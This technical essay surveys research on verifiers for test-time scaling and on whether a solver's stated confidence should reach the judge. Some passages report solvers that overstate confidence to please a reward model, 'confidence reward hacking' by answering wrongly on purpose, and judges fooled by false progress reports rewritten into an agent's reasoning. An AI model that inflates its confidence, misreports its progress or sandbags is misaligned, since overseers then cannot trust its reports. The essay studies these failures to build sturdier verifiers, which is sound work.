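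These results concern token probabilities, not stated confidence. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) provide a comparison with a stronger confidence signal, a probe. They tested several selectors on mathematics problems, with 16 attempts per problem from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

| Selector | MATH | OlympiadBench | AMC12 | AIME | Omni-MATH |
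|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.1% | 46.8% | 44.8% | 35.7% | 28.0% |
| Solver reads the attempts and picks one | 72.4% | 50.0% | 45.5% | 35.6% | 29.6% |
| Probe | 73.5% | 50.4% | 52.0% | 44.7% | 31.8% |
| Reward model | 73.8% | 51.3% | 52.8% | 44.8% | 32.3% |
| Multi-Sequence Verifier | 74.7% | 51.5% | 54.0% | 46.2% | 32.0% |

When the solver read its own attempts, it did worse than the probe on all five benchmarks and hardly better than the vote on three. The 7-billion-parameter reward model, which also reads the reasoning, did about as well as the probe. Reading the reasoning is therefore not always better than using confidence, especially when the same model made the mistakes.

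Neither result settles how a verifier compares with confidence in general. Kim and colleagues trained the probe on more than 14,000 attempts by this solver, but used a ready-made reward model that had not been trained on them. The probe's lead over the vote also contrasts with Xi and colleagues' results on factual questions and fits the idea that a probe can detect errors more easily in mathematics.

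### Scoring all the attempts together

The probe and the reward model score each attempt separately, while the Multi-Sequence Verifier also uses information from all the other attempts. Its inputs are the solver's internal states, so it's closer to a probe than to a verifier that reads text.

After the solver completes all its attempts, a short prompt gets a final answer from each. The Multi-Sequence Verifier passes the internal states for the tokens of those answers through one additional transformer layer, the kind of layer that language models are built from. Part of this layer combines information across all the attempts, part only within a single attempt, and part only across attempts with the same answer. The system then adds the share of attempts that agree with each answer and outputs a probability that the answer is right. Attempts with the same answer get the same final score.

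With 64 attempts, the module reached 58.7% on AMC12, compared with 55.2% for the reward model and 44.0% for the vote. On AIME, it reached 51.0%, compared with 49.0% for the probe. Kim and colleagues also trained a version of the module that received only one attempt at a time. It was 3.6 to 7.4 points less accurate on all five benchmarks, so the gain comes from using the attempts together, not from the extra layer.

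The advantage depends on having many attempts. With only four, the Multi-Sequence Verifier did slightly worse than a vote weighted by the probe's scores on all five benchmarks. Kim and colleagues found clear gains only with 16 or more attempts.

This result is evidence that some selectors should see confidence. The Multi-Sequence Verifier uses both the vote share and internal states that carry information about confidence, and it performs better with both. But it learned from marked attempts how much weight to give each signal. A general-purpose model that sees "confidence: 0.95" in a prompt hasn't been trained this way on that solver's attempts, so it may give the number too much or too little weight.

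### Comparing attempts in pairs

A verifier that reads text can compare attempts directly. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways for a solver to judge its own attempts. The solver either scores each attempt from 1 to 10 without seeing the others, or sees two attempts at a time and scores both.

Scoring attempts one at a time often fails because too many get the same high score. On one programming problem, only four of 16 attempts were correct, but 12 received a score of 10 out of 10. The selected attempt was a brute-force program that worked on the examples but was too slow for large inputs. When the solver compared attempts in pairs, it preferred a faster, correct program. On another problem, the only correct attempt scored 8 and a wrong one scored 10. Comparing in pairs ranked the correct one first.

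Comparing all pairs of 16 attempts would take 120 calls, so V1 uses a tournament. It first gives each attempt a minimum number of comparisons. It then matches attempts with similar results so far, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament, because those comparisons reveal the most about the ranking.

Each attempt's final score is a weighted win rate. A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and each comparison is weighted by the difference between the two scores divided by 9, with a small minimum. If an attempt wins one comparison by 9 to 3 and loses another by 6 to 7, the weights are 0.67 and 0.11, so the clear win counts six times as much as the narrow loss and the win rate is 0.67 / 0.78, or 0.86. As in Kwok and colleagues' method, the weighting uses the verifier's confidence, not the solver's.

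Comparing 16 attempts in pairs raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on the programming benchmark CodeContests from 66.1% to 73.3%, and the smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct's from 39.4% to 46.1%. GPT-OSS-20B also gained 10 points on the HMMT mathematics competition, but that is only three more correct answers on 30 problems.

Singh and colleagues also tested the method on 300 real software bugs from SWE-bench Lite. Gemini 2.5 Flash proposed eight fixes for each bug, then judged them using only the bug description and the code changes. Taking the first fix solved 26.3% of the bugs, scoring the fixes separately solved 28.3%, and comparing them in pairs solved 33.3%.

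Some of these gains could come from the extra calls, since the tournament can use up to three comparisons per attempt. But comparing in pairs also did better when both methods used the same total number of calls to make and judge attempts. With 64 calls, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 45% on programming problems when it compared attempts in pairs and 33% when it scored them separately. The choice of pairs also matters. On a version of LiveCodeBench, the tournament reached 76.3%, compared with 72.5% for the same number of random pairs.

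These gains and Agrawal and colleagues' finding that solvers lose accuracy when they check themselves can both be true, in part because the baselines differ. Singh and colleagues mainly compared judging attempts in pairs with scoring each one separately, while Agrawal and colleagues compared self-checking with a majority vote, which doesn't apply directly to programs. Singh and colleagues also used newer solvers and dozens of short pairwise comparisons per problem, rather than a single call. A designer whose solver produces programs therefore has more reason to try self-verification than one whose solver produces numbers.

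The ICML 2026 version of *V1* extends the tests to medical questions and tasks in a computer terminal. In its summary for general readers, the researchers write that most of the gain remains when the judge is a smaller model than the solver. They also say a confidently stated wrong answer often wins when the model grades each attempt alone. This would affect whether to show confidence to a verifier, but the summary includes no measurement to support the claim.

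### When the vote beats the verifier

Even a trained verifier can do worse than a vote if the system always returns the attempt the verifier scores highest. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to score whole solutions, using more than 11,000 problems, each with right and wrong solutions by several models. They then used it to choose among 32 attempts by a 32-billion-parameter solver.

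| Selector | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
| Majority vote | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Top-scoring attempt | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Vote weighted by score | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Average score with a penalty for few votes | 85.5% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 65.6% |

The top-scoring attempt was less accurate than the vote on all three mathematics benchmarks. With more attempts, its accuracy leveled off and even fell, for the same reason that returning the most confident attempt gets riskier.

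Combining the scores with the vote solved this problem. The last method in the table averages the scores of all attempts that gave an answer, then subtracts

α × ln(N) / (n + 1)

where *N* is the number of attempts, *n* is the number of votes for that answer and α controls the size of the penalty. Montgomery and colleagues set α to 0.5. With 32 attempts, an answer with one vote loses 0.87 and an answer with 15 votes loses 0.11. If scores ran from 0 to 1, a perfect score for a single attempt would fall to 0.13, while an average of 0.30 over 15 attempts would fall only to 0.19. The rare answer would lose despite its perfect score.

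This gave 69.1% on AIME 2025, 2.5 points more than the vote. That gain is less than one problem out of 30, and the narrow uncertainty intervals that Montgomery and colleagues report come only from redrawing attempts at the same problems. The small gains on the larger LiveBench Math and GPQA sets make a real benefit more likely.

Like the rule for overturning a vote, the penalty makes a less popular answer need stronger evidence to win. But its formula is the same for every solver. A designer who has problems with known answers could instead measure how often an answer with a given number of votes is right, and use that to decide how much evidence it needs.

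A system can hide the vote counts from the verifier and still use them. The verifier scores the solutions without knowing which answer is popular, and a formula then combines its scores with the votes. The same would work for the solver's confidence, if it adds information beyond the votes and the verifier's scores.

### What verification costs

Verification can take almost no compute, or more than making the attempts. A model that outputs only a score uses little because it reads each attempt once and writes no reasoning. A model that reasons before each verdict may write as much as the solver did.

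Montgomery and colleagues measured both kinds on AIME 2025 with 32 attempts per problem. The solver took 1,434 seconds on one graphics processor, and the small scoring model then took 1.7 seconds. Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter verifier that writes out its reasoning, took 3,424 seconds to check each attempt twice. A designer could use that time to make more attempts instead. When Montgomery and colleagues gave both approaches the same total time, the scoring model combined with the vote was more accurate for budgets under 22.5 minutes per problem. Heimdall did better only with larger budgets, where additional attempts no longer helped much.

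Kim and colleagues found an even larger difference in speed. The solver took about 130 seconds to read 16 attempts and pick one, while the Multi-Sequence Verifier took 0.006 seconds. The verifier was also more accurate, but it needs access to the solver's internal states and has to be trained on marked attempts.

Calling a verifier only when the attempts disagree reduces cost. The table shows the average cost per problem for Agrawal and colleagues' free-form judge, including problems where they didn't call it. The times assume that the solver makes its four attempts in parallel.

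| Benchmark | Tokens for four attempts | Extra tokens for the judge | Time for four attempts | Extra time for the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2,379 | 492 | 6.5 s | 3.5 s |
| MATH-500 | 4,592 | 2,234 | 31.8 s | 12.9 s |
| JEEBench | 7,548 | 5,170 | 31.4 s | 41.6 s |

The judge costs more on hard problems, partly because the attempts disagree more often. All four attempts agreed on 74% of the GSM8K problems but only 10% of the JEEBench problems. The token counts understate the difference in price, since a token from GPT-OSS-120B usually costs more than one from a small solver.

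Skipping the verifier when attempts agree can leave errors undetected on hard problems. On JEEBench, 46% of the unanimous answers were wrong. No verifier could have fixed these by choosing among the attempts, but one could have signaled that the solver should try again.

In *Calibrated Reasoning*, Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B as this kind of verifier. It read two attempts, explained its judgment and rated each from 0 to 10. If it judged both to be wrong, the solver made more attempts, even when the two answers matched. With a low limit on the number of attempts, this was more accurate than a majority vote. With a higher limit, it was about as accurate and usually needed fewer tokens. With Qwen3-32B as the solver, it reached 77% on AIME 2025 using three quarters of the vote's tokens. The verifier decides when to retry here, whereas Cao and colleagues use the solver's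 stated confidence to decide.

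## Test whether the verifier is swayed by stated confidence

One argument against hiding the solver's confidence from the verifier is that it discards information. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who weighs evidence correctly can't expect to choose worse by looking at more of it, provided that looking uses no resources. For each confidence score the verifier might see, the best choice given that score is at least as good as the choice it would have made without seeing the score, so the same is true on average over all possible scores.

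The proof assumes that the verifier gives the confidence score the right weight and that the score does not change in response to how the verifier uses it. Both assumptions can fail here. Hiding the score can therefore improve the verifier's choice only if the verifier gives it the wrong weight or the solver can gain by overstating its confidence.

### How a wrong weight changes the choice

Suppose exactly one of two attempts, A and B, is right, and the verifier's reading favors A by 4 to 1. The solver gave B the higher confidence score, and for this solver the higher score has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the score and the reading are independent evidence, the combined odds are 4 / 1.5, or about 2.7 to 1 for A, which gives A a 73% chance of being right. A verifier that treats the score as if its ratio were 6 gets odds of 6 / 4, or 1.5 to 1 for B, so it picks B, which is wrong 73% of the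 time, when it would have picked A with the score hidden.

Now suppose the reading favors A by only 1.2 to 1. The correct odds are 1.5 / 1.2, or 1.25 to 1 for B. Here the verifier does better with the score, even if it gives the score too much weight.

| Reading favors A by | Chance that A is right | Choice with the correct weight, 1.5 | Choice with a weight of 6 | Choice with the score hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
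| 1.2 to 1 | 44% | B | B | A |
| 4 to 1 | 73% | A | B | A |
| 8 to 1 | 84% | A | A | A |

Giving the score too much weight does harm only when the reading points against the score with a strength between 1.5 and 6. Showing this verifier the score lowers its accuracy by 45 percentage points in the 4-to-1 case and raises it by 11 in the 1.2-to-1 case. If close calls like the second were more than about four times as common as cases like the first, even this verifier would do better with the score. So besides showing that confidence sways a verifier, the designer needs to know how large the sway is compared with the score's true ratio, and how often the reading barely favors one attempt over the other.

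The ratio of 1.5 is realistic. In Xi and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-14B, stated confidence was higher for the right attempt in about 60% of pairs, counting ties as half, which gives odds of 1.5 to 1. The ratio that matters may be lower if, as Cao and colleagues suspect, surface features such as fluency influence both the score and the reading.

### Planted scores

The cleanest way to test whether stated confidence sways a verifier is to attach scores that the solver never gave. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this with 15 reward models, which are trained to score responses by how much people would prefer them. They used RewardBench, a benchmark of nearly 3,000 pairs of responses, one better than the other. They ended each response with a line giving a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). A prompt before the response asked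 for a confidence rating from 0 to 10, so that the reward model could interpret the number.

In one test, ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, compared two copies of the same response, one with a high confidence score and one with a low score. For better responses, it preferred the high-score copy 2,884 times and the low-score copy 89 times. For worse responses, the counts were 2,598 and 374.

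These counts show the direction of the bias but not its size. When two texts are identical, even a tiny weight on confidence decides every comparison, and a verifier that reasoned correctly and expected confidence to be slightly informative would also choose the high-score copy each time. A more informative test attached the high score to the worse response and the low score to the better one.

| Reward model | Prefers the worse response, no scores | Scores reversed, with the prompt | Scores reversed, without the prompt |
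|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 231 | 1,754 | 322 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 198 | 1,540 | 334 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 248 | 1,151 | 517 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 745 | 1,063 | 938 |
| StableLM-2-12B-Chat | 570 | 801 | 500 |

ArmoRM chose the worse response in 8% of pairs without scores and in 59% with reversed scores and the prompt. In the latter condition, ten of the 15 models chose the worse response in more than half of the pairs. These models had mostly judged the pairs correctly without scores, so they must have given the scores more weight than much of the text.

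The prompt makes a large difference. When Leng and colleagues removed it and left only the score, none of the 15 models preferred the worse response in most pairs. They describe the bias without the prompt as similar but more subtle. StableLM, at least, was an exception and preferred the low-score copy of an identical response, by 1,752 to 1,202 for the better response and 1,810 to 1,147 for the worse one. Explaining the confidence scale to a verifier may therefore make stated confidence sway it more, even if the explanation is meant to help it interpret the score.

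Real scores would probably have less effect than the planted ones, because the planted high and low scores always differed by at least 4 points out of 10, and Sonnet 4.6's scores for attempts at the same problem usually differed by far less. The test also can't show how much of the effect came from high scores helping a response and how much from low scores hurting it, because it never compared a scored response with the same response unscored.

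### Hedging and assurance in words

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) does make that separation, using words instead of numbers. The researchers built a benchmark, EMBER, in which the same answer appears in plain, hedged ("I'm not sure, but...") and assured ("I am confident that...") versions. They took the 20 most common phrases of each kind from model outputs, had GPT-4o work them into the answers, and had people check the results.

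One part of EMBER contains 823 pairs, each with a right and a wrong response to the same instruction. Five language models acted as judges and had to pick the right response. The table shows how often each judge was correct, averaged over both orders of presentation.

| Right response | Wrong response | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4-turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
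| Plain | Plain | 77.0% | 88.5% | 77.3% | 92.9% | 93.3% |
| Assured | Plain | 67.4% | 83.3% | 70.4% | 89.8% | 90.9% |
| Hedged | Plain | 46.8% | 72.0% | 58.0% | 86.3% | 88.3% |
| Hedged | Assured | 52.2% | 75.8% | 63.4% | 88.8% | 90.3% |
| Assured | Hedged | 89.4% | 93.5% | 88.4% | 93.1% | 94.8% |

These judges penalized hedging and did not reward certainty. All five were less likely to pick the right response over a plain one when it was worded with assurance. A hedged response did worst against a plain competitor and slightly better against an assured one. With these judges, the main risk was that a cautious but correct attempt would lose, rather than that confident wording would win them over.

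In the other part of EMBER, the judge marked a single answer as correct or incorrect and could see the reference answer. Hedging still changed the verdict. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of one solver's correct answers when they were stated plainly, 91.2% when stated confidently and 73.7% when hedged. GPT-4-turbo was the exception, accepting slightly more hedged answers than plain ones. Some of EMBER's hedges are strong, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", and a strict judge might reasonably refuse to count what follows as an answer.

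Nine people did the same task, three for each version. They judged 87.3% of the plain answers correctly, 87.3% of the assured ones and 87.0% of the hedged ones. Each group judged only 100 answers, so the comparison could miss a bias of a few points, but it rules out anything like GPT-4o's 19-point drop.

Hedging can hurt an answer much more when the judge has less other evidence for choosing between the responses. In a further test, Llama-3-70B compared answers from a stronger and a weaker GPT model, where both, one or neither could be right. The stronger model won 58.6% of the comparisons when its answers were plain and 22.8% when they were hedged. The drop was 36 points, compared with 16.5 for the same judge when exactly one response was right. This fits the odds calculation above, in which a cue changes the choice most easily when the other evidence is close to balanced.

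People also rely on confidence when they have nothing else. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, asked 25 people about obscure capital cities and showed them only the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's". The participants had to decide whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. They relied on the reply nearly 90% of the time when the opening was assured or plain, but looked up the answer about 90% of the time when it was hedged. So the wording swayed readers only when they had no reference to check the answer against, which is roughly how an ideal reasoner would behave.

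The wording did carry some information about whether an answer was right. In the same study, nine models from 2023 answered multiple-choice questions and were right 53% of the time when they sounded certain and 32% when they hedged. The odds of being right were about 2.4 times as high when they sounded certain. That ratio compares answers to different questions, and it is probably lower for attempts at the same question.

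In other versions of the capital-city game, Zhou and colleagues told participants after each of 50 rounds whether the reply had been right. Five confident wrong replies in the first 20 rounds lowered people's scores, and the scores stayed lower in later rounds even though the stated confidence was accurate by then. The participants had a track record they could use to judge how far to trust stated confidence, but a verifier that reads one problem in a fresh conversation has none unless the designer puts it in the prompt.

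### Tests on newer judges

The reward models in the planted-score test and the judges in EMBER date from 2024 or earlier. In EMBER, larger judges tended to be less sensitive to wording, so current models might be even less sensitive. Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that judges still respond to labels unrelated to quality, but those tests mostly use cues other than stated confidence.

*The Silent Judge* (2025) attached false labels to pairs of answers, then swapped them. On a set of creative writing, GPT-4o chose the first text 16 percentage points more often when its label said 2025 and the other's said 1950 than when the labels were reversed. For a Gemini model, the difference was 4 points. Both models also favored answers labeled as human over those labeled as from a language model, and answers of unknown origin did worst. An "expert" label helped an answer more than a "human" label did.

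In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had language models compare summaries under several conditions, including no labels, true labels, reversed labels and credible-looking badges that carried no information. They also added longer or more confident phrasing, and report that both reliably shifted the verdict even when the underlying summaries were identical. The judges' explanations shifted too, so a reasonable-sounding justification doesn't show that the judge ignored the cue.

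In their remedy, the judge first writes notes on each summary, quoting the source, and cannot change them later. It then scores the summaries using only the notes, and finally ranks them. The verdicts depended much less on labels than they did with an ordinary prompt or one that only listed the criteria. A verifier of reasoning could likewise check each attempt's steps before it sees any confidence score.

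Being able to check the facts doesn't fully protect a judge either. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two copies of a judge inspected the result of a database migration, and both confirmed that all 200 rows had moved correctly. One copy had also received a false note, supposedly from an expert who had screened the run. It deferred to the note and failed the run with a score of 0.70, while the other copy gave 0.99. A solver's confidence score could have a smaller effect, because it doesn't come with the apparent authority of an outside reviewer.

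None of these three tests gave a judge the solver's own confidence number. A different experiment suggests that newer models may also give confidence too little weight. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), models from 2025, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, could either answer a question or abstain. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points and abstaining earned nothing. Answering is worthwhile only if confidence is at least λ / (1 + λ), which is 0.91 when λ is 10.

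The models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty. Telling them to use their stated confidence when deciding barely changed this. But the results improved when the researchers applied the threshold formula to the same stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's average score, rescaled by the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. Gemini 3 Flash's rose from −0.52 to −0.17, even though its confidence was poorly calibrated, averaging 0.89 with a calibration error of 0.50.

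The reward models gave a planted score too much weight, while these models gave their own confidence almost none. A designer therefore can't assume that a new verifier will give confidence too much weight or too little. In the abstention test, at least, a formula outside the model made better use of confidence than the model did.

### A solver trained on the verifier's choices

Hiding confidence can help in a second way, by removing a reason to overstate it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to produce responses that a reward model scores higher. If stating a confidence of 10 raises the reward by the same amount for right and wrong answers, the solver gets the highest reward by always stating 10. High confidence is then equally common among right and wrong attempts, so its likelihood ratio falls to 1 and it gives a verifier no information.

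Leng and colleagues observed something similar. They trained Llama3-8B with an ordinary reward model, first with no prompts that asked for confidence. In a second condition, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for it, and the reward model's input included the stated score. The table shows the pooled AUROC of the confidence that the resulting solvers stated when they answered without written reasoning. The last two columns show results for two remedies.

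| Dataset | Before RLHF | No confidence in training | Confidence shown to the reward model | Score removed before judging | Reward model retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.518 | 0.502 | 0.500 | 0.534 | 0.570 |
| SciQ | 0.607 | 0.651 | 0.505 | 0.589 | 0.612 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.589 | 0.582 | 0.511 | 0.584 | 0.557 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.551 | 0.544 | 0.525 | 0.486 | 0.581 |
| Object Counting | 0.521 | 0.499 | 0.500 | 0.531 | 0.523 |
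| Professional Knowledge | 0.518 | 0.494 | 0.498 | 0.526 | 0.493 |

When the reward model saw the solver's confidence scores, they became almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. On GSM8K, the solver's accuracy was 10.46% and its calibration error was 89.54%. These add up to 100%, which implies that the solver gave nearly every answer 10 out of 10. The effect was much weaker in Mistral-7B, the other trained solver.

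The first remedy hides the score from the reward model during training. The system strips the confidence line, gets a reward r̂ for the rest of the response, and compares it with a running average r̄ of recent rewards. It then computes

r = r̂ + w (r̂ − r̄)(s − 0.5)

where *s* is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 and *w* is a constant, set to 2. Suppose the average is 1.0. A response with a reward of 1.5 ends up with 1.9 if the solver stated 0.9 and 1.2 if it stated 0.2. A response with a reward of 0.5 ends up with 0.1 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.8 at 0.2. High confidence now pays only when the response is better than average.

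This formula does not reward an accurate probability, because the adjustment is linear in *s*. A solver that expects its response to be even slightly better than average maximizes its expected reward by stating 1, and otherwise by stating 0. Leng and colleagues found that raising *w* from 0.5 to 2 reduced the calibration error on CommonsenseQA from 0.155 to 0.046 but lowered the solver's scores on two tests of general response quality, from 8.03 to 7.87 and from 14.7 to 13.7.

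The second remedy keeps the score visible and retrains the reward model. Each training pair is turned into four texts by showing both the better and the worse response with a high score and with a low one. The training pushes the reward model to rate the better response higher when it has the high score, and the worse response higher when it has the low score.

Retraining reduced the influence of confidence scores on the reward model for Llama3-8B but did not remove it. The reward model preferred the high-score copy of a worse response 1,127 times out of 2,982, down from 2,785 out of 2,962. It still preferred the high-score copy of a better response, though less consistently than before. With reversed scores, it chose the worse response 923 times, down from 1,542 but still well above the 535 times without scores.

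Both remedies lowered the solver's calibration error on all six datasets, compared with RLHF without confidence prompts. Leng and colleagues also say that both consistently raised AUROC, but in the table neither beat the baseline's AUROC on SciQ, and each fell below it on at least one other dataset. These remedies are therefore more useful to a selector for protecting confidence from damage than for improving it.

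### Rewards that make honest confidence optimal

If the developer knows the right answers during training, a different reward can make an accurate probability the solver's best report. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is right and *c* the confidence that the solver states. The squared-error penalty, also called the Brier score, is (1 − c)² if the answer is right and c² if it is wrong. Its expected value is

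p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on *c*, so the penalty is smallest when *c* = *p*. If a solver has a 60% chance of being right but states 0.9, its expected penalty rises by 0.3², or 0.09.

The second term is zero when *p* is 0, so a solver can avoid the whole penalty by giving a wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking and report that it occurs in practice when the reward permits it.

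Adding 1 point for a right answer fixes this. With honest confidence, the expected reward becomes p − p(1 − p) = p², which always increases with *p*, so the solver gains by answering as well as it can. But if the developer multiplies the penalty by *k*, the expected reward becomes p − kp(1 − p), which for *k* above 1 is negative whenever *p* is below 1 − 1/k. With k = 4, the solver would do better to answer wrongly on purpose on any problem where its chance of being right is below 75%.

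A logarithmic penalty also makes c = p the best report. *Rewarding Doubt* uses such a reward to train models to state calibrated confidence on factual questions. The logarithmic penalty is harsher on confident mistakes. A wrong answer stated at 0.99 confidence loses 4.6 points, compared with 0.98 under the squared-error penalty. But Tan and colleagues show that adding a fixed reward for being right doesn't remove the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose under a logarithmic penalty. With a 1-point reward, an honest solver with a 20% chance of being right would expect to score −0.30, while a deliberately wrong answer with confidence near 0 would score about 0.

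A reward for honest confidence works as intended only if the solver isn't also rewarded for winning the verifier's approval. Suppose the verifier favors confident attempts, so that stating a confidence of *c* earns the solver an extra *bc* points. The solver then maximizes *bc* − (*c* − *p*)², where *p* is the attempt's true chance of being correct, and its best report is *p* + *b*/2, capped at 1. With *b* = 0.4, it overstates its confidence by 0.2 until it reaches the cap, so all attempts with a true chance of 0.8 or more get a stated confidence of 1. If the verifier can't see the stated confidence during training, *b* is zero.

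Even a reward that gives the solver no reason to misstate its confidence may teach it little about which of its attempts is best. If the solver states its average success rate on a problem instead of the chance for each attempt, its expected penalty rises by the variance of those chances. If the true chances varied as much as Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence, which has a standard deviation of 0.048 within a problem and 0.270 across problems, the variance would be about 0.002 within a problem and 0.073 across problems. Training would then reward the solver about 30 times as much for recognizing hard problems as for recognizing bad attempts.

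### A swap test for a particular verifier

A designer can measure the sway directly, using the verifier, the prompt and the kind of problem that the system will have. The test needs pairs of attempts at the same problem, one right and one wrong. The verifier judges every pair three times, each time in a new conversation:

| Condition | Right attempt | Wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | No score | No score |
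| Aligned | Higher score | Lower score |
| Reversed | Lower score | Higher score |

The scores should be values that the solver gives in practice, such as 0.95 and 0.85, since a gap between 9 and 2 would exaggerate the effect. The attempts' text must stay the same in all conditions, and the designer should run each condition in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second position. Adding a condition in which only one attempt has a score shows whether the verifier rewards high scores or penalizes low ones.

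Let *h*, *a* and *r* be the verifier's accuracy in the hidden, aligned and reversed conditions. From the solver's real scores, the designer also needs *s*, the share of untied pairs in which the right attempt has the higher score. The forecast accuracy with visible scores is

s × a + (1 − s) × r

Suppose accuracy is 80% with hidden scores (*h*), 90% with aligned scores (*a*) and 60% with reversed scores (*r*), and that *s* is 0.6. The forecast accuracy with visible scores is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60, or 78%, so hiding them is better. If reversed scores lowered accuracy only to 70%, the forecast would be 82% and showing them would be better. In general, showing scores helps when *s* is above (*h* − *r*) / (*a* − *r*).

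EMBER's results allow the same calculation for wording. Seeing whether a response was assured or hedged would help GPT-4o only if the assured one were right in at least 67% of pairs. The threshold is the same for Llama-3-8B, and it is 56% for GPT-3.5-turbo, 72% for Llama-3-70B and 95% for GPT-4-turbo. Measurements of stated confidence by Xi and colleagues and by Taubenfeld and colleagues range from 54% to 60%, though these count ties as half, so the share among untied pairs would be somewhat higher. If numbers affected these judges as words did, most of them would probably have chosen better without seeing the solver's confidence.

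The test needs several hundred pairs. If visible scores change the verdict in 15% of 400 pairs, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy is about 4 percentage points, and halving it takes 1,600 pairs. As with discrimination, the designer should resample whole problems if any supply more than one pair.

The designer can use the same pairs to look for a prompt that makes the verifier less sensitive to stated confidence. Leng and colleagues' results are a reason to test the scores with and without an explanation of the scale. Another version could tell the verifier how often the higher-scored attempt was measured to be right, for example 60% of the time. A third could require the verifier to write notes on each attempt before it sees the scores, as Tapwal and colleagues would suggest. If one version looks best, it needs a second test on new pairs.

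The forecast assumes that misleading scores are equally likely on every pair. But a solver may be most overconfident in its most convincing wrong attempts, which are also the hardest for the verifier to reject. Showing the scores would then give worse results than forecast, and only a trial with the solver's real scores can show how much worse.

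## Build the verifier's input: cues that remain after the score is removed

A solver's confidence often appears in its reasoning as well as in the score at the end. Xi and colleagues reprint Qwen3-14B's attempt to name the first UK city to be European City of Culture. The model reasons that it was York, adds "I'm not 100% sure" and puts its confidence at around 85% because it has heard this before. It then answers York, with a score of 85, but the right answer is Glasgow. Deleting only the final score would leave both the 85% and the hedge in the reasoning for the verifier to read.

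The tone of an attempt also conveys how sure the solver is, so deleting every percentage would still leave hedged wording for the verifier to read. Xi and colleagues met a related problem when they replaced such numbers to make training data, and they needed a second model to check that the wording still fitted the new number.

### Hedges and reported checks

A general hedge such as "I'm not sure" is a confidence score in words, and the EMBER tests showed how much it can count against a right answer. But "I'm not sure whether the baking eggs come from the same 16" names an assumption that the verifier can check against the problem. Deleting that sentence would hide a good place to look for an error. Rewording it as "Assumes the baking eggs come from the same 16" keeps the assumption and removes most of the doubt.

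The verifier can redo a reported check that shows its work, such as "3 + 4 + 9 = 16, so no egg is missing", but not a bare claim such as "I've checked this twice". The bare claim may still be weak evidence if it appears more often in right attempts, but a solver can write it without checking anything. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) gives an example in which a model names the wrong woman as the girl in a Green Day video, writes "Let me make sure", and then repeats the claim. Weaker judges accepted the answer after reading this.

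If the solver can use tools, the evidence is the tool's output, not the solver's description of it. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) describes a web agent that had to book a trip starting March 30 but clicked March 31. Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as the judge, marked the attempt as a failure. The researchers then rewrote the agent's reasoning to say that the site had confirmed the right date, leaving the clicks and screenshots unchanged, and the judge marked the attempt as a success.

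Another test of this kind used nine judges and 800 attempts at web tasks. A more confident tone, with no new claims, raised the judges' acceptance rate for failed attempts by 5 to 10 percentage points. False reports of progress raised it by 20 to 30 points for two of the judges. Making the reasoning sound slow and careful had much less effect.

Phrases that imitate reflection can still affect a judge's choice in other settings. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between two responses, and DeepSeek judges then chose the second response more often. Removing such filler loses no information about either response.

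A designer could leave the text alone and warn the verifier not to trust it. In *Gaming the Judge*, a warning reduced the effect of false progress reports from 27 points to 18 for GPT-4o, and from 7.5 to 3 for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. But strong warnings also added 10 to 20 points to the share of real successes that judges missed. These misses matter less for a selector than for a pass-or-fail judge, since a verifier that is equally strict with every attempt can still rank them correctly.

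### Length and polish

Length can be evidence against an attempt, as the tests of DeepConf suggested. One variant in *Think in Parallel, Answer as One* (2025) uses it this way by keeping only the shortest reasoning texts. However, *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) describes a verbosity bias that can lead a judge to reward a longer response even when a shorter one is just as correct. A verifier with this bias would treat length as evidence for an attempt, so a formula outside the verifier could use length more reliably.

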